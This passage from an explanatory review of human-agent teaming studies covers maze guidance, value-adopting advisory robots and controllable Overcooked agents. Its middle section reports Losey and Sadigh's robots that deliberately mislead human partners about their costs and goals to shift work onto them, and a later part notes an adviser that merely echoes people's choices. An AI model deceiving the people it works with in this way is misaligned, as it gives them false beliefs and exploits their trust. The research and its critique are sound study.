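Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 people online to play five mazes with each agent, and analysed the results of 97. People caught the best target much less often with the supportive agent than with either form of guidance. Implicit and explicit guidance did not differ significantly on this measure, but people felt more strongly that they had the initiative when the guidance was implicit.

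The supportive agent did poorly because it helped people chase the wrong target, which is another example of yielding that locks in a bad plan. The implicit agent's results suggest that an agent can correct such a plan without making people feel that it has taken over.

However, a single question about initiative is a weak measure of autonomy. The explicit agent also displayed extra information, which Nakahashi and Yamada say is why people found it harder to work with. That information might have affected people's sense of initiative too. The small maze made the agent's intention easy to guess, and the ban on turning back made its first moves more informative than they would be on an open field, where a single step could fit many intentions.

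People also had no stake in one target over the other. This kind of guidance suits a person who wants the best result for the team but hasn't found the plan, perhaps because they look fewer steps ahead than the agent. In the three-target arena, an agent that headed early and obviously for A might lead the person to choose B. The person would then score 4 points less than with their own best plan, and might feel that they had made the choice themselves.

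### When guidance becomes manipulation

The implicit agent in the maze gave people a true impression of where it was going, but an agent can use the same method to create a false one. Losey and Sadigh (2019) illustrate this in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* with a robot and a person bringing plates to a table.

The robot and the person both want as many plates on the table as possible, but each would rather the other did the carrying. They have two turns, and either can bring up to two plates per turn, but they can't carry plates at the same time. At the end, each earns a point for every plate on the table. Carrying u plates in a turn takes 0.2u² points off the robot's score or 0.25u² off the person's. The person doesn't know the robot's penalty.

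| | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts straightforwardly | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot misleads the person | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A straightforward robot would carry a second plate whenever the point earned exceeded the extra cost. Carrying one plate costs c and carrying two costs 4c, so the robot would stop at one only if c were above 1/3. A person who trusts the robot to act straightforwardly sees it carry one plate and concludes that carrying must be hard for it. If they first thought every value of c between 0 and 1.5 equally likely, they now estimate it at 2/3 on average, more than three times the true value. They then carry the other plates themselves.

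Someone who suspects the robot of bluffing may do better, but only if they already have a good idea of its cost. In the version where the person was confident that the cost was low, the robot could not mislead a suspicious person and carried all four plates. When the person had no idea of the cost, even a suspicious person carried two.

The deception lowers the pair's combined payoff from 6.4 to 4.8, so an agent maximising that total would avoid it. In other cases, such an agent could have a reason to mislead its partner. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table together. The person began by greatly underestimating how much weight the robot gave to saving effort. The robot first pulled the table away from its destination. The simulated person concluded that the robot gave little weight to getting there and took over the pushing. Both did better than when the robot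 simply pushed towards the goal.

The misleading robot could do worse than the straightforward ones when the simulated person drew no conclusions from its behaviour, because pulling the table backwards was then wasted effort.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a pole on a moving cart with a robot's help. The robot's objective was to keep the pole upright while getting the person to do more of the work. One version of the robot always helped, while the other started by unbalancing the pole.

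People put in more effort with the robot that unbalanced the pole, and the pole stayed upright less of the time. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, with average ratings of 5.05 and 5.45 out of 7, but their agreement that the robot was trying to keep the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. The differences in effort and in this belief were statistically significant, although the sample was small, at ten people.

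The robot had acted as if it were working against people who shared one of its goals. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a patient who leans too heavily on a robot gets less exercise. A patient could agree to such a robot in advance and still benefit. But the volunteers ended up with a false idea of their partner's goals, and most people would probably object to that in a colleague, even if the work went well.

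### Adopting the person's values

If a person refuses an agent's advice because they care about different things than the agent does, the agent can change its goals. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied a robot that advises a person searching buildings for threats. At each building, the person can send in an armoured robot first, which protects them but takes time, or go in without it. The advising robot recommends one of these options, and the person decides.

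Let w be the weight somebody puts on health, and 1 − w the weight on time. In the simulations, an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 units of health and using the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is d, protection is the better choice when

10·d·w > 10·(1 − w), or w > 1 / (1 + d).

Suppose the person has a w of 0.7 and the advising robot has a w of 0.5. When d is 0.3, protection is worthwhile only if w is above 0.77, so both prefer to go in without it. When d is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.59, so the person wants protection but the robot still advises against it. Similarly, in Bhat and colleagues' simulations, a difference in values reduced trust mainly when threats were common.

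The robot learns w from the person's choices, but it has to allow for people who follow its advice out of trust. In the model, the probability that the person accepts a recommendation is

t + (1 − t)·p,

where t is their trust, between 0 and 1, and p is the probability that they would have chosen that action anyway. Suppose p is 0.9 for somebody who cares mostly about health and 0.1 for somebody who cares mostly about time. If t is 0.8, they accept advice to use protection with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.82, so the robot learns little when they do. A refusal is nine times as likely from the person who cares about time, whatever the level of trust. In this model, disagreement tells the robot far more than agreement does, provided that it treats a refusal as information about values and not just as stubbornness.

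Twenty-four students each completed three missions of 40 buildings, with a different version of the robot each time. One version assumed the person shared its weights. Another learned the person's weights and used them to predict what the person would do, but kept its own for giving advice. A third, adaptive version learned the person's weights and adopted them.

| | Assumed shared weights | Learned but kept its own | Learned and adopted the person's |
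|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

All the differences were significant except the one in performance. Learning the person's values barely affected trust unless the robot also acted on them. The gain in trust must also have depended on how badly the original weights fitted these students, since a robot with a better starting guess would have had less to gain.

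Bhat and colleagues think that participants had enough information to make much the same decisions whichever robot advised them. If so, the adaptive robot mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. That made the work feel easier, and participants thought they were performing better. It could also make people trust an adviser that never corrects them. The performance measure could not fully show this, because it weighted health and time by each person's own stated preferences.

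Bhat and colleagues warn against always adopting a person's values. In their simulations, trust stayed low when both the person and the robot were extremely cautious. The robot recommended protection because it was worthwhile on average, but the simulated person judged the advice by its outcome, and in many buildings the precaution wasted time. They also note that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task. If several people depend on how quickly the search finishes, a robot that adopts the searcher's values makes that concession for all of them.

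### Letting the person steer

An agent doesn't have to infer what a person wants if the person can set its behaviour directly. Klein and colleagues had listed the ability to redirect a partner as one of the requirements for joint activity. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested this in the *Overcooked* kitchens.

They trained an agent on the usual reward for finished soups plus an adjustable reward for each of three jobs: putting onions in the pot, filling dishes and delivering them. The weights on these extra rewards varied at random during training, and the agent could observe them, so it learned to adjust its behavior to the weights. Afterwards, a person could set a weight to 1 to encourage a job, −1 to discourage it, or 0 to leave it alone.

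The varied training helped even when nobody used the controls. In a first experiment, 59 people played with the adjustable agent, with all its weights set to 0, and with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They scored higher with the adjustable agent in four of the five kitchens.

In the main experiment, 116 people earned a bonus for every dish. In each of two kitchens, they played three rounds with an agent whose settings they chose, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings they couldn't see. People set two controls, one of which combined filling and delivering dishes.

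After adjusting for differences in score, people rated the agent they controlled about one to one and a half points more effective and enjoyable than either of the others on a 21-step scale. They found it no more predictable than the agent with visible but fixed settings, but they found both about two points more predictable than the agent with hidden settings. Seeing the settings therefore seems to have been enough to make the agent predictable. When people picked a partner for a final round, they were most likely to choose the agent they could control.

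Letting people control the agent may also prevent some clashes. If someone tells the agent to handle the onions and leave the deliveries alone, it is less likely to take a dish they were reaching for. McDonald and Gonzalez did not measure such clashes, but the settings people chose are consistent with this idea. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better.

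McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that these people wanted a predictable partner and were willing to give up some points for it. They may also not have known which settings scored best, since they had only three rounds in each kitchen to find out. Either way, a person who controls the agent can lock the team into a weaker plan, as can a person whose agent always yields.

Giving people control also leads them to expect that the agent will follow their settings. People rated both visible agents lower when they thought the agent had strayed from its settings, and the effect on effectiveness and enjoyment was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. An agent that overrides a person's instruction for the good of the team may therefore annoy them more than one that never took instructions.
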